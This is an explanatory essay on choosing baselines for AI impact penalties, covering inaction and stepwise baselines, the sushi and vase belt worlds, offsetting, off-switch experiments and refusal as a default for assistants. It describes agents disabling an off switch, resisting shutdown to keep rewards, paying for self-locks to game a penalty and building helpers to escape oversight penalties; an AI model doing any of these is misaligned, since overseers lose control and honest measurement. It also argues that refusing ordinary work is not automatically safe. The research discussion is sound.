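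Even a good default action for a car, such as carrying on along the road, is sometimes unsafe. In an example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an autonomous car comes up behind a stationary car and drives into a fence to avoid it, injuring its passenger, Bob. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. If an unhurt Bob scores 0, the fence −10 and the collision −50, the car did 40 points of good compared with carrying on along the road. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* instead uses an outcome as its default, Bob uninjured, and compared with that outcome the car harmed him. An extra condition keeps this from counting as harm in the strict sense because the alternative was worse, so the manufacturer can argue that its policy was justified. This kind of default needs no null action or safe policy, but the car may have had no way to achieve it, so a designer can't use it to decide what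 the car should have done.

### Other people on the road

The definitions of inaction get stranger when applied to people, as researchers have done while debating impact measures. For example, if a driver's 30-mile trip normally takes 40 minutes, we can ask what effect the other drivers have on her.

Suppose a driver's trip takes 40 minutes in ordinary traffic. If doing nothing means that the other drivers stop acting now, they all fall asleep at the wheel, there are accidents everywhere, and her trip takes, say, four hours. Compared with that, the others save her 200 minutes on every trip just by staying awake. If doing nothing means that the others never left their garages, the roads are empty, and she could drive at 120 miles an hour and arrive in 15 minutes. Compared with that, the others delay her by 25 minutes on every trip. Neither result matches how people think about traffic, in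 which ordinary drivers have roughly no effect on each other and a driver who falls asleep has a large one.

Comparing people's behaviour with what others expected of them gives the ordinary answer. It also matches the view of Ada, who expected her tablet at eight and would score the robot's performance at −3. But an expectation is a prediction about a world that didn't occur, and a designer would have to find out what people expected. Some people have no settled expectation, or change their minds afterwards about what they should have foreseen. And if everyone expects a certain driver to speed, his speeding counts as having no effect.

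The traffic example also shows that it matters how many agents disappear at once. Armstrong and Levinstein use this in a thought experiment about two AIs and an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI works out the horizontal coordinate for aiming a laser and the other works out the vertical one, and each judges its own impact as if the other were off. The laser misses if only one coordinate is correct, so each AI counts its contribution as almost no impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid. This works only if neither AI finds out that the other is running. If two such robots met in a corridor, each would have to act on an assumption it could see was false, and Armstrong and Levinstein expect their behaviour to become undefined. The same accounting would hide harm that takes two systems to cause, and Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known risk that many low-impact AIs could have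 a large impact in total.

### Does anything single out inaction?

Inaction may be just one alternative among many, singled out only because it feels like a natural zero. The mathematics supports this view, since a standard reinforcement learning problem consists of states, actions, probabilities and rewards, and does not mark any action as "nothing". The researchers who use an inaction baseline all add it themselves: Krakovna and colleagues assume a special no-op, Marklund and colleagues add an extra table, and Armstrong and Levinstein use a wire with a gas in it.

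The formula works just as well with any other reference point. The household robot's options were worth 10 for doing nothing, 12 for washing the dishes, 30 for repairing the heating and 6 for boiling the blankets. If the zero point is the expected value of picking one of these at random, which is 14.5, washing the dishes becomes a bad action with a score of −2.5. If the zero point is the robot's usual habit of washing the dishes, doing nothing scores −2.

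Deciding what an agent caused requires comparing what happened with what would have happened if it had done something else, and the dispute is over which alternative to use. The usual defence of inaction, that a baseline doesn't have to be good and only has to filter out what the agent did not cause, is therefore circular.

Unlike most other agents, a machine has an off switch and a date on which somebody decided to start using it. Each makes one comparison natural for the person facing the decision. A family wondering whether they were right to buy the robot should compare it with the neighbour who would have kept coming, at 9. If they are deciding whether to send it away tonight, the right figure is 6, and for someone deciding whether to switch it off while it is on the stairs, it is −5. The robot itself faced a different choice at eight o'clock, between the tablet and the vacuuming. A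 single reference for all four decisions would be wrong for at least three of them.

### Refusing and stopping in AI assistants

For an AI assistant that answers questions, the usual null action is a refusal. A refusal can do harm even though it seems to add nothing to the world. A person who asks an assistant about a drug interaction, when she might have phoned a pharmacist, is in the same position as Ada waiting for the robot. If the assistant refuses, she has less time than if it had never existed, and she may conclude that nobody can answer her question.

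Anthropic rejects refusal as a neutral default for its model Claude. It published *Claude's Constitution* in January 2026, uses it in training, and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to help in a "watered-down, hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way". It writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially" safe and that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty, because Claude might do so much good, for example by running experiments to defeat diseases. Anthropic grants that an unhelpful response may be less likely to assist in something harmful. It still wants potential harms weighed against the benefits of acting, including educational and economic ones, so a refusal needs justification like any other response.

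Anthropic admits that it has an interest in this conclusion, since it needs Claude to be helpful in order to operate as a company. But the argument holds without that interest, for the same reason that standing still was the wrong zero point for Ada's robot.

The constitution also gives an example of how a hand-written fallback could go wrong. Anthropic imagines training Claude to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even in unusual cases where that isn't in the person's interest. It worries that Claude would generalize from this to caring more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Comparing a single action with a single default would not detect this effect on the model's other behaviour.

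Anthropic lists a few things that Claude must never do, such as giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. These rules prohibit actions and never require them, so refusing is a default that always complies with them, even if it has other bad effects.

Anthropic treats stopping differently from refusing. It wants Claude not to undermine people with the proper authority when they act as a check on it, for instance by telling it to stop. Anthropic ranks this above Claude's broader ethics, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, because training is imperfect and a model's values could be wrong without anyone having noticed. The rule concerns who may stop Claude, and it doesn't depend on stopping being harmless.

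Stopping partway can do a lot of damage when an assistant works as an agent. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, deleting each from the old as it goes. Finishing is worth 5 and never starting is worth 0. Stopping after 4,000 records is worth −20, because it leaves two incomplete lists and orders that nobody can match to a customer. OpenAI's Model Spec lists controlling side effects as a way to limit mistakes, and under a standard like that, the split database would be a side effect of stopping. An agent with doubts about the job does the least damage by raising them before it moves the first record. If the doubts come later, it may do better to finish copying, or to move the 4,000 records back, than to stop where it is.

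## The moment from which inaction is counted

An agent that finishes moving the customer records scores +25 compared with stopping partway and +5 compared with never starting, although both alternatives count as doing nothing. The two comparisons differ only in when the inaction begins.

When a designer uses the comparison with inaction as a score, the moment from which inaction is counted often doesn't affect what the agent does, because gains and losses cancel over time, as they did for the robot at the tap. An impact penalty counts the size of a change, or only losses, so gains and losses no longer cancel. The choice of moment then affects what the agent does, and a bad choice can give it a reason to take food away from a diner or to destroy something it has just rescued.

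### Four baselines

Let sₜ be the state after t steps, so that s₀ is the state when the agent starts running. Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵏ(s) the state after k such steps.

| Baseline | State used for comparison | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | The world as it was when the agent was switched on |
| Initial inaction | Iᵗ(s₀) | The world as it would be now had the agent never acted |
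| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) | The world as it would be now had the agent skipped only its latest action |
| Future inaction | Iᵏ(sₜ), for k = 1, 2, 3 … | The world as it will be k steps from now if the agent does nothing from here on |

The starting-state baseline comes from work on safe exploration, which tries to keep an agent from making irreversible mistakes while it learns. Some of those methods train a second policy to return the agent to its starting state. Armstrong and Levinstein use an initial inaction baseline, the world without the AI. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. Naiff and Goel named the "future inaction" baseline, with which the agent makes the comparison before it acts. A stepwise baseline with inaction rollouts makes the same comparison just after the action.

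Suppose the household robot opens a window, waits for an hour, and then washes the dishes. During the second hour a resident eats the last of the bread, and during the third it rains and the floor under the window gets wet. The robot receives a penalty of 1 for every hour that each difference from the baseline lasts.

| Hour | What happens | Differences from the starting state | From initial inaction | From stepwise inaction |
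|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot opens the window | Window | Window | Window |
| 2 | The robot waits, and a resident eats the bread | Window, bread | Window | None |
| 3 | The robot washes the dishes, and rain wets the floor | Window, bread, floor, dishes | Window, floor, dishes | Dishes |
| Total | | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The bread counts against the robot only under the starting-state baseline. The wet floor counts under the starting-state and initial inaction baselines, but not under the stepwise one. The open window counts three times under those first two baselines and once under the stepwise one.

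With a future inaction baseline and an accurate weather forecast, the robot receives a penalty of 4 when it opens the window, 3 for three hours of open window and 1 for an hour of wet floor. Waiting adds no penalty, and the dishes add 1. The total is 5, as under initial inaction, but the penalty for the puddle comes while the robot can still leave the window shut.

The baselines also differ in how much the agent has to know. The starting state baseline requires a record of one moment. Stepwise inaction requires a prediction one step long, plus whatever rollout the designer adds. Initial inaction requires a prediction that gets longer every day. A robot that has worked in Ada's house for three years would have to work out how those years would have gone without it, including whether the neighbour would have moved away. Naiff and Goel note that the future inaction baseline replaces this counterfactual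 about the past with an ordinary prediction of what an action will cause.

Turner and colleagues connect each baseline to an assumption about how the world came to suit people. The starting state is a sensible baseline if people arranged things well before the agent arrived, and initial inaction is sensible if processes already under way are making things better. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so an hour after the robot repairs the heating, the world already reflects the residents' response.

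### The sushi belt

Krakovna and colleagues use a small grid world, a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant, to show what goes wrong with the starting-state baseline. The belt moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person at the end eats the dish if it arrives. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there without touching the dish, or step onto the belt on its way and push the dish off. Both routes take the same number of steps.

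If the person eats the sushi, that sushi can never exist again. The agent didn't cause this, but it is a loss compared with the starting state, and the agent can prevent it by taking the dish away. Suppose the lost sushi counts as a deviation of 1 and the scale β is only 0.1. Leaving the dish alone then gives the agent 50 − 0.1 = 49.9, and taking it gives 50. A smaller β doesn't solve the problem, because the agent loses nothing by taking the dish, and any penalty above zero makes leaving it the worse choice.

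This is interference, in which the agent stops other people or natural processes from changing things so that the world stays near the baseline. If the baseline is initial or stepwise inaction, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the agent has no reason to touch it.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, turned the idea into a test for any penalty. The designer removes the task reward, so that only the penalty is left, and checks whether any policy scores better than the baseline policy, such as standing still. If one does, the agent has an incentive to interfere, since it would depart from the baseline even with no task to do. In the restaurant, an agent penalized for differences from the starting state would take the dish away even if there were no goal square. Their own method rewards an agent for keeping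 future tasks possible, but only as far as they would have been possible if the agent had done nothing from the start. They proved that in a deterministic world no policy then beats the baseline policy, because standing still already earns the full reward.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to a world with chance in it. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a person walks into a room where the agent is standing and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not prevent this when it happens, and should not break the vase itself when it doesn't. If the designer averages over what might have happened, the baseline contains an average of 0.9 vases. When the person does knock the vase over, the room falls 0.9 short of that baseline, and the agent could have avoided the shortfall by blocking the door. The designer should instead compare the result with what would have happened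 on this particular visit without the agent, when the vase would have broken anyway. In a simulation, a researcher can find this out by replaying the same random numbers without the agent, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone could do so outside a simulation.

Initial inaction also protects only what people would have done without the agent, not what they do in response to it. Suppose the robot repairs the heating and the residents start having friends over on Saturdays. If the robot had never acted, the house would be cold and nobody would visit, so every visit counts as a deviation and the robot has a reason to turn the guests away. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized for the guests once, as part of the forecast when it makes the repair, and afterwards they belong to the baseline. It still has some reason to prefer a repair that people will react to less,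 such as one it doesn't tell anyone about.

### The rescued vase

The second belt world has the same machinery, with a vase instead of the sushi. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. An episode, or one attempt from start to finish, lasts 20 steps. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off and then leave it alone.

Under initial inaction, the vase is broken in the comparison world. An agent that has rescued the vase is therefore far from the baseline while the vase is whole, and it can return by putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues use the term "offsetting" for an agent undoing its own earlier effects to return to the baseline. The agent keeps the reward of 50, because that was for taking the vase off the belt.

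The incentive can be strong. Suppose the vase would have broken at step 5, and the agent loses 2 points for each step on which the vase's condition differs from the baseline. If the agent keeps the vase safe, it loses 32 points over the 16 steps from 5 to 20. If it puts the vase back and the vase breaks at step 8, it loses only 6 points, for steps 5, 6 and 7.

With a stepwise baseline and rollouts to the end of the episode, the agent receives the whole penalty of 32 when it takes the vase off. Putting the vase back is a new action with its own penalty of 26, because it makes a difference from step 8 to step 20 compared with leaving the vase where it is.

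| What the agent does | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction with rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Rescues the vase and leaves it | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 32 = 18 |
| Rescues the vase and puts it back | 50 − 6 = 44 | 50 − 32 − 26 = −8 |

The starting-state baseline causes no trouble here, because the vase was whole at the start. An agent using it would preserve both the vase and the sushi. The two worlds have the same physics, but people want the sushi to reach the end of the belt and don't want the vase to.

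Lindner and colleagues trace offsetting to the way designers write task rewards. A designer usually rewards the event that marks the task as done, such as lifting the vase. The reward leaves out the consequences that are the reason for the task, such as the vase staying in one piece, because nobody can list every consequence of every task. The agent therefore gets no reward for those consequences but is penalized for them. The designer could instead reward each step on which the vase is safe. In the example above, any reward over 2 points a step would make keeping the vase safe the better choice.

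The same structure looks worse with higher stakes. A medical robot cures a patient who would have died on Friday. From Friday on, the baseline contains her death, and every day she lives is a deviation that the robot could end. Naiff and Goel add that the agent may want to reverse things it did long ago, perhaps before it had any impact penalty, without regard to the harm the reversal does. By then other people may have made decisions that depend on the change. (Some undoing is welcome, such as shutting a door one has opened, and a rule that removes every reason to offset removes that one too.)

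The stepwise baseline doesn't prevent an agent from arranging in advance for its action to be undone. Suppose a machine beside the belt lifts the vase off at the press of a button and sets it down again a few steps later. The agent presses the button and gets its reward of 50. The rollout from that moment ends with a broken vase, and so does the rollout in which the agent did nothing, so the agent is penalized only for the few steps in between. If the vase breaks at step 8, as before, the agent scores 44, compared with 18 for a rescue that isn't undone.

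### What happened in the belt worlds

Krakovna and colleagues ran experiments in both worlds in the 2019 revision of their paper. Their agent learned by tabular Q-learning. It kept a table of estimates of Q(s, a) for every state and action, and corrected an entry each time it tried that action in that state. This method works only when there are few enough states to list. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes. The agent began by acting at random, the share of random actions fell to zero over the first 9,000 episodes, and for the last 1,000 it did what it had learned. The researchers repeated every set-up with 20 random seeds so that one lucky run would not decide the result.

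The experiments combined the starting-state, initial inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with three deviation measures: unreachability (how hard it is to get back to the baseline state), relative reachability and attainable utility. Each combination was run with eight values of the scale β between 0.1 and 300, and the best was kept. A performance function that the agent never saw measured whether it did what the designer wanted, with a score of 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the unwanted one, such as taking the sushi or breaking the vase.

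| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty at all | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0 with relative reachability and attainable utility; no interference with unreachability | Good with every measure |
| Initial inaction | Near 1 with every measure | Offsetting in five of eight variants, none in two, mixed in one |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 with every measure | Good with every measure |

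The failures are more informative than the successes because β was chosen using the hidden performance function. A score of 0 means that the agent misbehaved at all eight values of β, while a score near 1 means only that it behaved at one or more of them. Someone tuning a real robot would not have the hidden function to find such a value.

Two of the passes don't reflect well on the penalty. Unreachability avoided interference in the sushi world because the moving belt makes the starting state impossible to recover whatever the agent does. The penalty was always at its maximum, so it gave the agent no reason to prefer one route to the other. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary on DeepMind's safety blog, says that unreachability avoids interference "arguably, for the wrong reason". In the vase world, the two variants that passed under initial inaction penalize only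 irreversible changes. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent received no penalty for the rescue and had nothing to offset. Offsetting becomes a problem again if the designer also wants to discourage reversible disruption.

Agents without any penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the other belt world. The 0.8 is far higher than the score with a penalty that uses the wrong baseline. It probably comes from the tie between the two routes, since an agent that neither gains nor loses by taking the sushi will sometimes take it. The Future of Life Institute explains that the researchers designed the belt worlds to expose bad incentives that penalties create, so an agent without a penalty should behave correctly. These two worlds can therefore show which penalties do harm, but not that any penalty helps. To test that, the researchers used another world, in which an agent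 without a penalty pushes a box into a corner and scores 0.

The 2020 paper removed the tie by making the route past the sushi longer. An agent with only its task reward then never interfered. An agent that also earned a reward for keeping future tasks possible, with no baseline, took the longer route to get the sushi in every episode. With an initial inaction baseline added, it never interfered. With a small neural network in place of the exact calculation, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

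Turner and colleagues found the same pattern using attainable utility and separate tests. They reused the vase test, and tested for interference with a pallet moving towards a person. The agent was supposed to let the pallet pass. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. The starting-state variant stopped the pallet, the initial inaction variant put the vase back on the belt, and the stepwise variant did neither.

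That agreement is some evidence, though the experiments are closely related and all tiny. Krakovna and colleagues call their worlds simplistic and the results a proof of concept. Each world contained one object that mattered. The results confirm that the incentives exist and that an agent which optimises well enough will act on them, but they give little evidence of how often a large system with an approximate model of a real house would do so. The stepwise baseline is still in use. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it for the reasons Turner and colleagues gave: it doesn't penalise the same action repeatedly, and an agent which does nothing receives no penalty.

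### Paying for a lock

Some penalties also give an agent a reason to restrict itself. Armstrong (2020), in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit what it can choose later. He objects that others can exploit such an agent by selling it restrictions that do it no good.

In his example, a robot on a grid earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight steps away. There is also a red button seven steps away, which nobody wants the robot to press. The penalty is the change in how well the robot *could* pursue the goal of reaching the red button. The direct path to blue passes within three steps of the red button.

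Suppose the blue button is worth 20, and the red one is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ to a robot n steps away. A robot that never moved would still be seven steps from red, which would be worth 4.8. Both the starting-state and the initial inaction baselines use that value for comparison. At its closest, the robot is three steps from red, which is then worth 7.3, so the penalty for that step is 2.5. The penalties over the whole walk total 9.4, which leaves the robot 10.6 of the 20 from the blue button.

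Suppose the robot can put a time lock on the red button, so that reaching it always takes seven steps. The gauge then stays at 4.8, and the robot incurs no penalty on its way to the blue button. It would give up anything less than 9.4 for the lock. The robot was never going to press the red button, and it takes the same path to the blue one with or without the lock, so the lock changes only the penalty. People, by contrast, usually bind themselves because they expect to be tempted, as when someone gives their cigarettes to a friend.

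Armstrong first made the argument about the stepwise baseline, though the post's final title names the other two baselines. The post still includes the stepwise version, but with the numbers above, the robot gains much less from blocking its own moves. Each step is compared with standing still, so the robot's penalty is 2.5 in total for approaching red and 2.5 for moving away again, or 5.0. If it could block its own last few moves towards red for the next 31 steps, its penalty would be 4.5 for the sudden loss of access and nothing after that.

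In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong concluded that the inconsistency came from the way the penalty measures change, not from resetting the baseline at every step. Attainable utility depends on the best the agent could do with the actions available to it, so the agent can change the measurement by limiting its own future actions. A penalty that depends only on the state of the world is an ordinary reward, which gives the agent no reason to limit itself in this way.

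Armstrong says this makes the agent only "kinda" time-consistent, because the distinction between actions and states is partly a matter of notation. If a robot can no longer go south, a designer could equally say that it has lost an action or that it is in a new state, "south is locked", where trying to go south does nothing. Under the second description, the agent is formally consistent but still locks the door.

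The direct solution is to measure features of the world, such as whether the vase is whole, instead of the agent's abilities. But somebody then has to list the features that matter, and measuring options was meant to avoid that list.

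## What the step-by-step comparison misses

The stepwise baseline passed both belt-world tests because it compares the world only with how it would be if the agent had skipped its latest action. For the same reason, it can miss delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Suppose the fall takes three steps and the penalty counts broken vases. Just after the drop, the vase is still whole, as it would be if the agent had held on, so the penalty is 0. One step later, the agent's latest action was to stand and watch. The vase would be falling without that action too, so the penalty is 0 again. When the vase hits the pavement, it is broken in both the actual world and the comparison world, so the agent is never penalized for dropping it.

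### Comparing two forecasts

Inaction rollouts fix this case by basing the penalty on how far two forecasts differ, both of which assume that the agent does nothing more. One forecast starts from the state the agent has reached, and the other starts from the state it would be in if it had skipped its action.

Krakovna and colleagues turn the moment-by-moment comparison from the coffee example into a formula. They define the rollout value of a state s as

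RV(s) = (1 − γ) × [V(s) + γV(I(s)) + γ²V(I²(s)) + …]

Here I(s) is again the state after one step of doing nothing, and V is the quantity the penalty measures. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Suppose a whole vase counts as 10, a broken one as 0, and γ is 0.9. A vase in the agent's grip has a rollout value of 10. A vase that will be whole for only three more moments has a rollout value of (1 − 0.9³) × 10, or 2.7. Letting go therefore brings an immediate penalty of 7.3. While the agent watches the vase fall, the two forecasts are identical, so it receives no further penalty.

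The weighting shrinks the penalty for distant harm. If the vase breaks after 50 steps instead of three, the penalty is only 0.05. Raising γ to 0.999 increases it to 9.5, but on the winding road the same setting cut the penalty for the spilled coffee to 0.2. If a car can cause both kinds of harm, its designer can't penalize both adequately by adjusting γ.

Turner and colleagues compare the forecasts at only one future moment. This is simpler to compute, but it leaves out everything that happens later. If that moment is nine steps ahead, the agent gets no penalty for a vase that takes twelve steps to land.

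One of their experiments tests delay in a small grid world, where an agent shuts down after two steps unless it first disables an off-switch. The agent can reach its goal only by disabling the switch, but the researchers wanted it to accept the shutdown. The penalty measured how much each action changed the agent's ability to pursue 30 other, randomly generated goals. Shutdown destroys that ability, so comparing staying on with shutting down should give a large penalty for disabling the switch.

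A one-step comparison gives almost no penalty for disabling the off switch, because an agent that waits for one step can still disable the switch on the next. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single extra goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor from their experiments, 0.996, staying on indefinitely is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now and 249 if it waits a step first. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with shutdown would give 250. In the tests, the agent without rollouts disabled the switch unless the penalty was weighted so heavily that the agent would never finish any task. The agent with rollouts as far as the ninth step left the switch alone. As in their other tests, the agent with rollouts also had a perfect model of its world, while the one without them learned by trial and error.

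### The door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for a delayed harm when it sets that harm in motion, and preventing the harm afterwards doesn't reduce the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to go from a house to a store. To leave, it must open the front door, and if the door stays open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent receives the whole penalty for the vase when it opens the door, because the forecast from that moment includes a broken vase. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and closing it removes none.

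They argue this from a six-state diagram and did not train an agent on it. Krakovna said on AXRP that writing the case as a small environment gave her a better sense of what she meant by a delayed effect.

A numerical example with a car approaching a red light shows the same problem. The agent earns a reward of 150 for driving along a straight road from A to B, and each step subtracts 1 from the reward. Once the car is moving, it keeps moving unless the agent brakes, and a pedestrian is crossing at a red light ahead. Hitting the pedestrian counts as a loss of 100. The penalty counts only losses, and the forecasts use no discount.

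| Situation | Action | Forecast after the action | Forecast had the agent done nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parked at A | Accelerate | Pedestrian hit | Pedestrian unhurt | 100 |
| Rolling towards the light | Keep rolling | Pedestrian hit | Pedestrian hit | 0 |
| Rolling towards the light | Brake | Pedestrian unhurt | Pedestrian hit | 0 |
| Waiting, light now green | Accelerate | Road clear | Road clear | 0 |

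Suppose running the light takes three steps in all and stopping takes five. An agent that runs the light scores 150 − 100 − 3 = 47, and one that stops scores 150 − 100 − 5 = 45. Both lose 100 points for accelerating, so their scores differ only by the two extra steps, and the agent runs the light. If the penalty counted every change, good or bad, the agent would lose another 100 points for braking, because braking changes what was going to happen, and stopping would score −55.

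No size of penalty makes this agent both drive and stop. If hitting the pedestrian carries a penalty of 10,000, accelerating incurs that penalty even for an agent that would have stopped, so the car stays parked.

With the initial inaction baseline, the comparison world contains a parked car and an unhurt pedestrian throughout. If the designer penalizes a lasting harm only once, running the light still scores 47, while stopping scores 150 − 5 = 145. Signed scores would also work, because accelerating would score −100 and braking +100, which cancel just as opening and closing the tap did. But signed scores require the designer to specify which changes are good, and impact penalties were supposed to require less than that.

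### When undoing is right

An agent that closes the door behind it is offsetting, just like an agent that puts a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the effect is part of the objective. The agent opens the door only to leave for the store, and letting wind into the house is not part of that objective, so undoing this effect is desirable. The agent takes the vase off the belt to save it, so putting it back would defeat the purpose.

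Neither inaction baseline makes this distinction. The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo anything, including its own delayed damage, while the initial inaction baseline gives it a reason to undo both. The starting-state baseline handles both cases correctly, but it brings back the incentive to take the diner's sushi.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial inaction baseline, combined with a task reward for every step on which the task stays done. They admit that no task reward can list everything the agent should leave alone, but they think it's reasonable to expect one to specify what the agent should achieve, including the survival of the vase.

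If the designer can't change the reward in this way, another option is to restart the baseline whenever the agent receives a reward, so that the agent is compared with a world in which it has done nothing since then. When the agent lifts the vase off the belt and collects its 50 points, the new comparison world has a safe vase in it, so putting the vase back on the belt counts as damage. The driver gets no reward before B, so its comparison world still contains the parked car, and the driver stops at the light.

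This works only if rewards are rare. If a company rewards its delivery robot for every metre, the baseline restarts at every step and becomes the stepwise baseline again. Each restart also makes whatever the agent left undone part of the new default. If the agent collects its reward at the store while the door at home is still open, it has no reason to go back and close it. The designer can add rollouts at each restart, so that the agent is at least penalized for the open door when it reaches the store, which gives it a reason to close the door when it leaves home.

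The initial inaction baseline is also awkward for standard learning methods because it depends on how long ago the agent started, while those methods assume that the current state contains everything the agent needs to know. One solution is to pick a single state at random from a forecast of what would happen if the agent never acted, and use it as the baseline throughout. Another is to compare the agent's whole plan with inaction once, at the start, but this requires a model that can predict the result of every action, not only of doing nothing.

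### Three objections and a causal proposal

Lindner and colleagues object to rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Their first objection is that a reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also outweigh any bad consequences of the finished task. Suppose a rescued vase drips on a wooden floor and does damage of 2 a step. If the designer gives a reward of 5 a step for keeping the vase off the belt, the agent has no reason to prefer a dry vase on the belt to a dripping one on the floor.

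They also point out that many tasks have no moment of completion. A robot that keeps a house clean, or a program that trades shares, earns rewards as it goes, and the designer would have to say which states count as done.

The remaining objection is that the rewards give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down. An agent that earns 5 points a step for a safe vase stops earning them when somebody switches it off, even though the vase is just as safe. This depends partly on how the designer treats the end of an episode. If the agent expects the rewards to continue after shutdown for as long as the vase is safe, it loses nothing by being switched off. It would still resist shutdown if it expected someone to put the vase back in danger afterwards.

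Lindner and colleagues conclude that the field needs a new baseline that prevents undesirable offsetting but allows the desirable kind. They suggest building it from a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The agent would have to leave alone anything downstream of its goal but could undo anything else. In the belt example, an arrow leads from the goal, "vase off the belt", to "vase whole", so the agent would have to leave the vase whole. In the house example, separate arrows lead from "door open" to "vase broken" and "agent at the store". The broken vase is not downstream of the goal of being at the store, so the agent may prevent it.

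The proposal needs a correct causal graph, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend it to tasks without a goal state. It would also preserve consequences that nobody wants. If the goal is to bring the shopping home, the empty packaging on the kitchen floor results from reaching the goal, so a robot that followed the rule strictly would leave it there.

### Forecasts that stop the agent halfway

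When an action makes sense only as part of a series, a rollout predicts a disaster that wouldn't actually happen. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a jump. In the rollout, the agent can take off but can't prepare to land. Suppose a robot has to jump over a gap to deliver a parcel, with a reward of 20 for the delivery and a penalty of 40 for a fall. The robot gets the penalty of 40 for taking off, even if it has landed safely a thousand times, so it never delivers the parcel.

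They suggest forecasting what the agent would really do next, for example by assuming it follows its current policy. This solves the jump, because the robot has its own reason to land, so the forecast includes a landing. It doesn't solve the red light. Suppose the agent plans to brake, so accelerating carries no penalty. Once the car is rolling, the agent chooses again. Keeping going is the same as doing nothing, so it carries no penalty either, and it saves two steps. The agent now prefers to run the light, so the earlier forecast was wrong. If the forecast accounts for this change of mind, accelerating carries a penalty of 100 again, and an agent that accelerates anyway still runs the light. It would need a way to commit itself to braking.

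Another fix is to penalize a predicted harm only if it then occurs. Someone who pushes a vase off a table and catches it has done no damage, although a forecast made between the push and the catch would show a broken vase. Under this rule, the driver gets no penalty for accelerating until the car hits the pedestrian. Running the light carries a penalty of 100 and stopping carries none, so the driver stops, even if it reconsiders on the way. The drawback is that at every step, the agent has to simulate two futures to the end of the plan, store the results, and match each predicted harm with what later happens. This matching is reliable only if the agent can predict other people and the consequences of its actions almost perfectly.

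### Building a helper

An agent can also avoid a stepwise penalty by having something else do the work. Suppose that it builds a helper, a second machine or a program that pursues the same task. The argument takes three steps:

1. After building the helper, the agent does nothing at every step.
2. Its latest action is then always the same as doing nothing, so in a deterministic world the actual state and the baseline state are identical and the penalty is zero.
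3. The helper is part of the environment in both worlds. Whatever it does, it does in both, so none of it adds to the penalty.

The helper can pursue the task without restraint, as long as it leaves the agent able to do nothing. The push-button machine beside the conveyor belt was a simple helper of this kind. A software agent could get the same result by scheduling a script to run overnight.

Rollouts close part of the gap. When the agent switches the helper on, the forecast from that moment includes everything the helper will do, so the agent incurs the penalty then. But that penalty depends mostly on the lasting result, while the agent's own work is penalized move by move. Suppose a robot earns 30 points for sorting 20 boxes in a garage, which requires carrying every box out to the drive and back. If it does the job itself, the penalty counts each of the 40 moves as a change of 1, so it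 scores 30 − 40 = −10. If it builds a helper and stands still, it loses 5 points for building the helper and 4 for the lasting change in the order of the boxes. Leaving aside the short time the boxes spend outside, it scores 30 − 5 − 4 = 21.

The helper in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an initial inaction baseline that starts when the agent builds the helper. This makes offsetting possible again, because a helper could sort the boxes, wait for the robot to collect its reward and then mix them up again, leaving almost no lasting change to penalize.

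One proposed defence is to add a goal that any departure from the original state would affect, so that the forecast with the helper always differs from the forecast without it. The designer then doesn't have to define what a helper is. But the penalty for building the helper must be larger than the penalty for doing the work directly, or the agent will still have reason to build it. The designer will have set the scale of the penalties low enough for the agent to do something useful, so a small penalty won't deter it.

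With an initial inaction baseline, the comparison world contains no helper because the agent never built one. The result then depends on whether the penalty measures facts about the world or the agent's own abilities.

| What the penalty measures | Stepwise baseline | Initial inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | The helper escapes it | No escape |
| Losses in the agent's own abilities | The helper escapes it | No escape |
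| Gains in the agent's own abilities | The helper escapes it | The helper mostly escapes it |

If the penalty measures facts about the world, a vase broken by the helper counts the same as one broken by the agent, so using the helper doesn't avoid the penalty. If it measures losses in the agent's abilities, the agent is still penalized, because it can no longer reach any state with a whole vase. The exception is a penalty meant to stop the agent from becoming too powerful, which the agent can avoid by staying weak and letting the helper become powerful. The helper then has to ignore the agent's orders, since an agent that could command a powerful helper would be powerful itself, but a helper built to pursue the agent's goal doesn't need orders.

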